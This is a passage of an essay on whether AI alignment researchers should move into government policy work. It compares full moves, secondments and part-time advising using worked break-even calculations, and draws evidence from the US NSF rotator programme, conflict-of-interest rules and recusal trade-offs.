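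An advantage of working in policy first is that contacts and an understanding of institutions take years to build and probably go out of date more slowly than knowledge of current AI models. But someone who later wants to do alignment research will be competing with the thousands of applicants described above, without recent technical work. Starting in policy therefore suits people who are fairly sure they want to stay there and so don't expect to move into research later.

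Someone who does research first also gives up more by leaving later. In the worked example, the break-even value rises from 0.44 to 5 as a junior researcher becomes a senior one. The people whose research goes best would have the most authority with officials, but their departure would also do the most damage. Someone who plans to move once established may therefore find that the move no longer makes sense.

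For most beginners, a year or two of technical work is probably enough before deciding whether to move into policy. It gives them a credential that employers recognise and some evidence of how good they might become. A shorter trial may not, since employers told MATS that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well under close supervision. After the year or two, they could ask their supervisor whether they seem likely to lead their own research. If the supervisor says no or hesitates, policy has become more attractive, and they would still lose little by moving.

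## Secondments and part-time advice

In the earlier worked example, a senior researcher had to add policy value worth five years of a new researcher's work for each year in government, because the move meant two years without research and then a search for a way to return to it. A secondment is a temporary posting during which the employer keeps the researcher's job open, so returning is easier. A researcher who advises a government part time keeps the research job throughout.

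### When splitting time beats choosing one job

Whether a researcher should split the week between research and policy work depends on how the value of each job grows with the days spent on it. Suppose a researcher would produce 12.5 units of value more than the next-best hire in a year of full-time research, or 12 more in a year of full-time policy work.

In one version of the example, each day a week spent on research is worth 2.5 units. The first day a week spent on policy advice is worth 5, because officials save their hardest technical questions for it. The second is worth 3, the third 2, and the fourth and fifth 1 each, because routine meetings fill the time.

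In the other version, research needs long unbroken stretches, and policy influence depends on being in the building when a decision comes up. Working d days a week then yields 0.5 × d² units in research and 0.48 × d² in policy. A full week yields the same totals as before, but a single day yields only about half a unit in either role.

| Days in research | Days in policy | Total if the first day of advice is worth most | Total if both jobs need long stretches |
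|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

If the first day of advice is worth the most, the researcher should add days until the next one is worth less than a day of research, which happens after two days. If both jobs need long stretches of work, any mix is worse than doing either job full-time, and a nearly even split is the worst.

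Holding two jobs also takes time, since each has its own meetings and paperwork. The best mixture beats full-time research by 3 units, equivalent to 1.2 days of research a week. If the overhead from the second job takes more than 1.2 days a week, the researcher should drop that job.

Checking a draft rule or the design of a test can probably be done part-time, while steering a bill through a legislature probably needs sustained attention. A researcher who mainly supervises others can spare a day more easily than one in the middle of a difficult proof. People whose work needs long uninterrupted stretches can still do both jobs through secondments, which let them alternate by the year instead of by the day.

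### How the arrangements work

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the main American law for lending staff to the federal government, lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and other levels of government. It doesn't cover AI companies, so it is most useful to alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study*, a loan can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more if it benefits both organisations. The researcher usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency reimburses most or all of the cost.

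The federal personnel office, OPM, says agencies can arrange part-time and intermittent staff loans as well as full-time ones. The regulations in the eCFR require a written agreement. They also count two loans as continuous service if the gap between them is 60 days or less, so going home for a month doesn't start a new period of service. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to borrowed staff, who generally have to stay out of matters that affect their home institution's finances.

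American agencies can also appoint special government employees, with or without pay, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Working one day a week uses about 52 of those days. These advisers can keep an outside job, even at a company, but must stay out of particular matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's, unless the agency grants a waiver. Christiano held this kind of appointment when he worked one day a week at CAISI.

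Some academics have worked for UK AISI while keeping a university post. Christopher Summerfield, for example, became a research director at the institute while remaining a professor at Oxford. The two employers have to agree how to divide the researcher's time and salary, so the terms vary. A joint post can last for years, which gives officials longer to get to know the researcher than a secondment does. The researcher also has to follow both employers' rules on publication and outside interests.

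The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for a panel of up to 60 members, with renewable two-year terms. Members keep their main jobs and can be paid for particular tasks. They must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests, so an alignment researcher employed by an AI company can't join. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Act set August 2026 as the date for the Commission to begin enforcing its rules on these models, which should give these alerts more effect.

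Writing for the International AI Safety Report is a smaller commitment. Yoshua Bengio again chaired the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts again contributed. Contributors can write a section or comment on drafts while continuing their research. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so its effect on any one decision is hard to trace. But officials in many countries can use the same few weeks of a researcher's work. The next-best contributor may be nearly as good, though, because such a prominent project can choose among many willing academics.

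### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The NSF, which funds American research outside medicine, has borrowed academics to help run its grant competitions since 1970. These academics, called rotators, find reviewers for each proposal, run the panels that discuss them, and recommend which to fund. Between 2004 and 2014 the NSF employed nearly 800 rotators from about 400 institutions. Middleton's *Stepping into NSF*, a 2022 *Physics Today* article, put the usual number at between 220 and 300, about a quarter of the agency's scientific staff. In 2015 rotators made up about 15% of the NSF's whole workforce, compared with less than 1% at other federal research agencies.

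NSF rotators can spend up to 20% of their time on their own research. In 2022 the NSF also paid for up to 12 trips a year to their home institutions. According to *Rotator Program*, the NSF's current guide for applicants, rotators need approval for a research plan, typically every year. While at the agency, they can apply for NSF money only to continue or extend work the NSF already funds. They can apply for new grants the day after they leave, but for the first year someone else has to negotiate with the agency on their behalf.

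A rotator who keeps one day a week for research may get less than a fifth of their normal research done. Middleton reports that both theorists and experimentalists find it hard to keep a research group going, and that the two jobs easily spread into evenings and weekends. The article advises assistant professors to wait until they have tenure, and suggests combining a rotation with a sabbatical or going near the end of a career. The advice about tenure matters less to junior alignment researchers at companies or nonprofits, who have no tenure deadline, but their employers may not be willing to hold their jobs open.

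*Rotator Study* (Freyman 2022), the NSF's own evaluation, reports that the vast majority of rotators return to their home institutions, whereas only about a quarter of AAAS policy fellows return to their previous field. Keeping rotators' jobs open probably explains part of the difference. But the typical rotator in one sample was a professor more than 20 years past the doctorate, with much more to go back to than a recent graduate, and many AAAS fellows never wanted to return.

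The programme's financial cost has been controversial. In 2013 the NSF's inspector general found that rotators cost more than similar federal employees. The federal pay cap did not apply to them, and the NSF compensated them for lost consulting income. In 2017 the NSF stopped those payments and began requiring home institutions to pay 10% of a new rotator's salary and benefits, unless it granted a waiver.

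Freyman found that rotators cost more than comparable federal staff up to 2018, but less in 2019 and 2020. By 2020 home institutions helped pay for 90% of the loans, up from half in 2016. The saving is less impressive than it sounds, because federal staff had also become more expensive and home institutions had taken on part of the rotators' cost. The comparison covers only salaries and benefits, so it leaves out rotators' living allowances and research travel, as well as travel and bonuses for permanent staff. It also doesn't count the research that rotators would otherwise have done.

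### What returning rotators gave their colleagues

Two studies looked for a benefit at the home university. In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein studied 101 academics whose departments had a returning rotator and who had won no NSF money in the five years before the rotation. They matched these academics with 330 similar ones in similar departments without a rotator.

In the five years after rotators returned, their colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each from the NSF, compared with $69,169 in the comparison group. Kolympiris and colleagues estimated the gain at $138,367 after allowing for other differences. It was larger when the rotator had been at the university longer, worked on similar topics, or stayed longer at the NSF.

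Interviews suggested that the rotators had helped by pointing colleagues to programmes they hadn't known about, reading drafts, and explaining what reviewers wanted. Six of ten interviewees without earlier NSF funding described valuable help from the rotator, while all five who already had funding said they hadn't needed much. Favouritism seems a less likely explanation, because the colleagues' grants led to about as many papers and citations as other people's. But Kolympiris et al. found no increase in the number of grants, and the grants were no larger than the NSF average, so it isn't entirely clear where the extra money came from.

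The second study concerned newcomers. Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, followed 210 academics who took their first faculty job in a department with a rotator. They used three comparison groups:

| Comparison group | People | Difference it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits to the same departments who did not overlap with the returned rotator | 25 | Some departments are better at winning grants |
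| Other students of the same doctoral advisers | 104 | Some people had better training |
| Recruits to similar departments at the same universities | 60 | Some universities give more help with grants |

In the comparison with the first group, the estimated gain was about $200,000 over the two years after the rotator's return, nearly half the size of an average first NSF grant. The gain was smaller but still positive in the comparison with students of the same advisers. The newcomers became more likely to win small and medium grants, but not large ones.

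The benefit faded after two years. Hoenen and Kolympiris give two reasons: people who had just won a grant had less time to apply for another, and the rotator's knowledge became less useful as the NSF's priorities changed. A researcher returning from an AI policy post should expect at least the second problem, since a change of minister or the release of a new model can make their knowledge of government obsolete.

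Kolympiris and colleagues argue that a secondment brings benefits that lighter involvement does not. They point out that rotators had often served on NSF review panels before their secondments, but that the rotators' colleagues gained only after the full-time stay. This does not count against part-time advice, because the study included only colleagues who had won nothing from the NSF in the five years before the rotation, so it could not have found an earlier gain. The larger effect of longer stays is better evidence that time inside the agency matters.

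### Why the rotator studies settle little about AI policy

Neither study measured what happened to the rotators' own research after they returned. Interviewees told Kolympiris and colleagues that rotation mostly came at the expense of research, at least in the short term. Nobody seems to have estimated how large this loss was or how long it lasted, though these are the most important figures for an alignment researcher.

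In the five years before going to the NSF, the 37 rotators in the first study published an average of 8.6 papers each, while their colleagues published 23.2. Earlier in their careers the rotators had published more, with 40 papers to 32. Many may have gone to the NSF when their research was already slowing, in which case the secondment displaced less research than their earlier record suggests. A simple comparison of papers before and after the rotation would give the wrong answer, and a better study would compare the rotators with academics whose output had dipped in the same way but who stayed at their universities.

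The gains to colleagues also overstate the gain to science. Better proposals from one department do not increase the NSF's budget, so extra money for one group mostly means less for another. Science gains only if the better-advised applicants do better work with the money than the people they displaced would have done. Rotation helps most when the advice wins funding for good ideas that would have been rejected for poor presentation, but it may only help applicants present ordinary ideas better.

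A rotator returning from the NSF brings back knowledge of grant-making that nearly every colleague might use, because the NSF runs much the same competition every year. An alignment team has no equivalent use for knowing how a ministry works, but it could use a better idea of which evidence officials need before they will act on a safety claim. A returning secondee might redirect a research project on that basis. That knowledge could be worth more than a grant, but the secondee may have learned the most useful parts from confidential tests and be unable to share them.

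The closest match is probably an academic alignment group applying to the Alignment Project, the fund led by UK AISI. A former secondee who had assessed proposals for the fund could help the group much as rotators helped their colleagues. If that help improved the research rather than just moving money between groups, it would reduce L, the research lost after the post.

### What happened to the rotators after 2025

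In April 2025 a travel freeze at the NSF was stopping staff from doing some of their basic duties. Harvey and Hiar (2025) reported in *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* that some rotators might be reconsidering the job. The agency then told staff in a memo that it would cut its temporary workforce from 368 to 70, according to E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. The 368 included visiting scientists whom the NSF pays directly, as well as academics on loan.

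NSF's *Organizational Excellence*, a chapter of the agency's 2026 budget request, planned to cut loan posts from 300 to 70. It said the cut would help the agency support the administration's priorities, including AI. The same chapter of the 2027 request asked for 150 posts, compared with 287 in the plan for 2025. It gave no figure for 2026, so the number of rotators now at the agency is uncertain. Budget requests are also a poor guide to what happens, since Congress gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice what the administration had proposed.

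Rotators have also lost authority. In October 2024 they led six of the NSF's eight directorates, its main scientific departments, and half of its 36 divisions. Permanent staff now lead the directorates. Zhang (2026) explains in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that the change had a legal reason. Rotators are not federal employees, and guidance from 2022 bars them from supervising people who are. Although an adviser without staff can still be influential, q is probably lower for someone who can recommend a programme but not direct the people who run it.

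The NSF also chose not to renew temporary appointments where it saw "not a good match" between a person's skills and the administration's priorities. AI is one of those priorities, so an alignment researcher might be safer than most, though the priorities could change. Rotators whose appointments ended early could return to their universities, whereas Burns had resigned from his research job before the government reversed its decision. A secondment therefore limits how much research is lost to political changes, though it doesn't protect the policy value of the post.

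### Short stays, divided loyalties and recusals

Critics often say that secondments end just as officials begin to trust the secondee. The larger gains after longer rotations are consistent with this criticism, and leaders of AI safety organisations thought it took one to three years of policy experience to make an impact. A researcher who needs six months to learn how a department works has only six useful months left in a one-year posting.

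How much this matters depends on the task. Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments within days of arriving at UK AISI, because officials needed technical help immediately. Persuading a department to change its strategy takes much longer. Extending the secondment can help, as can staying on afterwards as an adviser, which Irving planned to do. If the task depends on trust and neither option is possible, the researcher should probably take a longer post or none.

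Company staff on loan raise a more serious problem. Suppose an AI company lends a researcher to a government body that tests models from the company and its competitors. The researcher expects to return to the company and may own shares in it. Even a scrupulous person in that position might find it harder to recommend delaying the company's next release. Competitors might also refuse to give the government body early access to their models while a rival's employee works there, which would hinder testing by the rest of its staff.

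Supporters of such loans can reply that much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the companies, and that a government without it may write rules that are easy to evade. This is a good argument for hiring former employees of AI companies, but a weaker one for borrowing current ones. A government that does borrow them could publish their financial interests and limit them to work that affects all developers alike, such as improving the statistics of a test. Borrowing from universities avoids the most direct conflict of interest, although academics may have research grants from AI companies or hope to work at one. OpenAI, for example, helps fund the Alignment Project, so some researchers who don't work for a company will still receive company money.

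The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, which means staying out of the matters concerned. But it can take away exactly the work for which the government wanted the adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser's day a week would be worth 1 unit of policy value a year without any restrictions:

| Work | Value per year | After recusal from own company | After recusal from all model testing |
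|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the adviser's own company's models | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing other companies' models | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| General standards and methods | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Christiano's recusals at CAISI after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board were of the broader kind. An agency with many experts can give the work a recused person can't do to someone else. The NSF does this routinely when rotators can't handle proposals from recent collaborators, because it has plenty of other programme staff. A small testing centre may have nobody else who understands the subject as well.

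Recusal limits an adviser less when their knowledge is general. Someone who knows how models detect that they are being tested can help design a better test without seeing a particular company's results. Before accepting an advisory post, a researcher should ask for the expected recusals in writing and estimate how much useful work they could still do. Both may change if the researcher later joins a board, takes a grant or starts negotiating for a job.

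### The senior researcher's choice again

The senior researcher's break-even value of 5 assumes that q is 0.8 and that 3 units of research are lost in each year of the two-year post, plus another 2 after it ends. A unit is a new researcher's yearly output.

Suppose the same person takes a one-year secondment instead and keeps a fifth of the time for research. The yearly loss falls to 2.4. L falls to 0.5, because the absence is shorter, the researcher stays in practice, and the old job is waiting. If q is still 0.8, the break-even value is:

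(2.4 + 0.5/1) / 0.8 = 2.9 / 0.8 ≈ 3.6

Most of the benefit depends on the job actually being kept open. If L stayed at 2, the researcher would have to make up all of that loss in one year, and the threshold would be 5.5, higher than for the two-year move. The threshold also returns to 5 if q falls to 0.58, which could easily happen if the researcher spends the first few months learning how the department works.

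The two thresholds are not quite comparable either, because the secondee spends only four days a week on policy. If policy value rises in proportion to time, 3.6 units from four days equals about 4.5 from five. The secondment's threshold is still lower, but only modestly.

A lower threshold doesn't always give a better result. The next table shows each option's net value for posts of different quality, assuming q is 0.8 and policy value is proportional to time.

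| Value added by a full-time year in policy, beyond the next-best hire | Two-year move | One-year secondment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The secondment is better than the longer move for posts worth up to about 5.3 units a year, and it does less damage if the post turns out badly. For a very valuable post, the longer move is much better, because the secondee returns to research after a year even though the policy work was more useful.

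Part-time advice has the lowest threshold. If the researcher gives up one day a week and loses a fifth of the research, the yearly loss is 0.6 units. If nothing is lost afterwards, the advice has to be worth 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 units a year. An adviser whose weekly day would be worth 1 unit a year without recusals would meet that threshold, but would fall short after recusal from just their own company's models. If the interruptions took away 30% of the research instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to about 1.1 units.

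A senior researcher who is unsure how valuable a policy post will be could start with a one-year secondment that both employers have agreed can be extended. After about nine months, the researcher should know whether officials are using the advice, and can return to their old job if they aren't. If the post turns out to be one of the rare, very valuable ones, an extension lets the researcher stay without first giving up that job.
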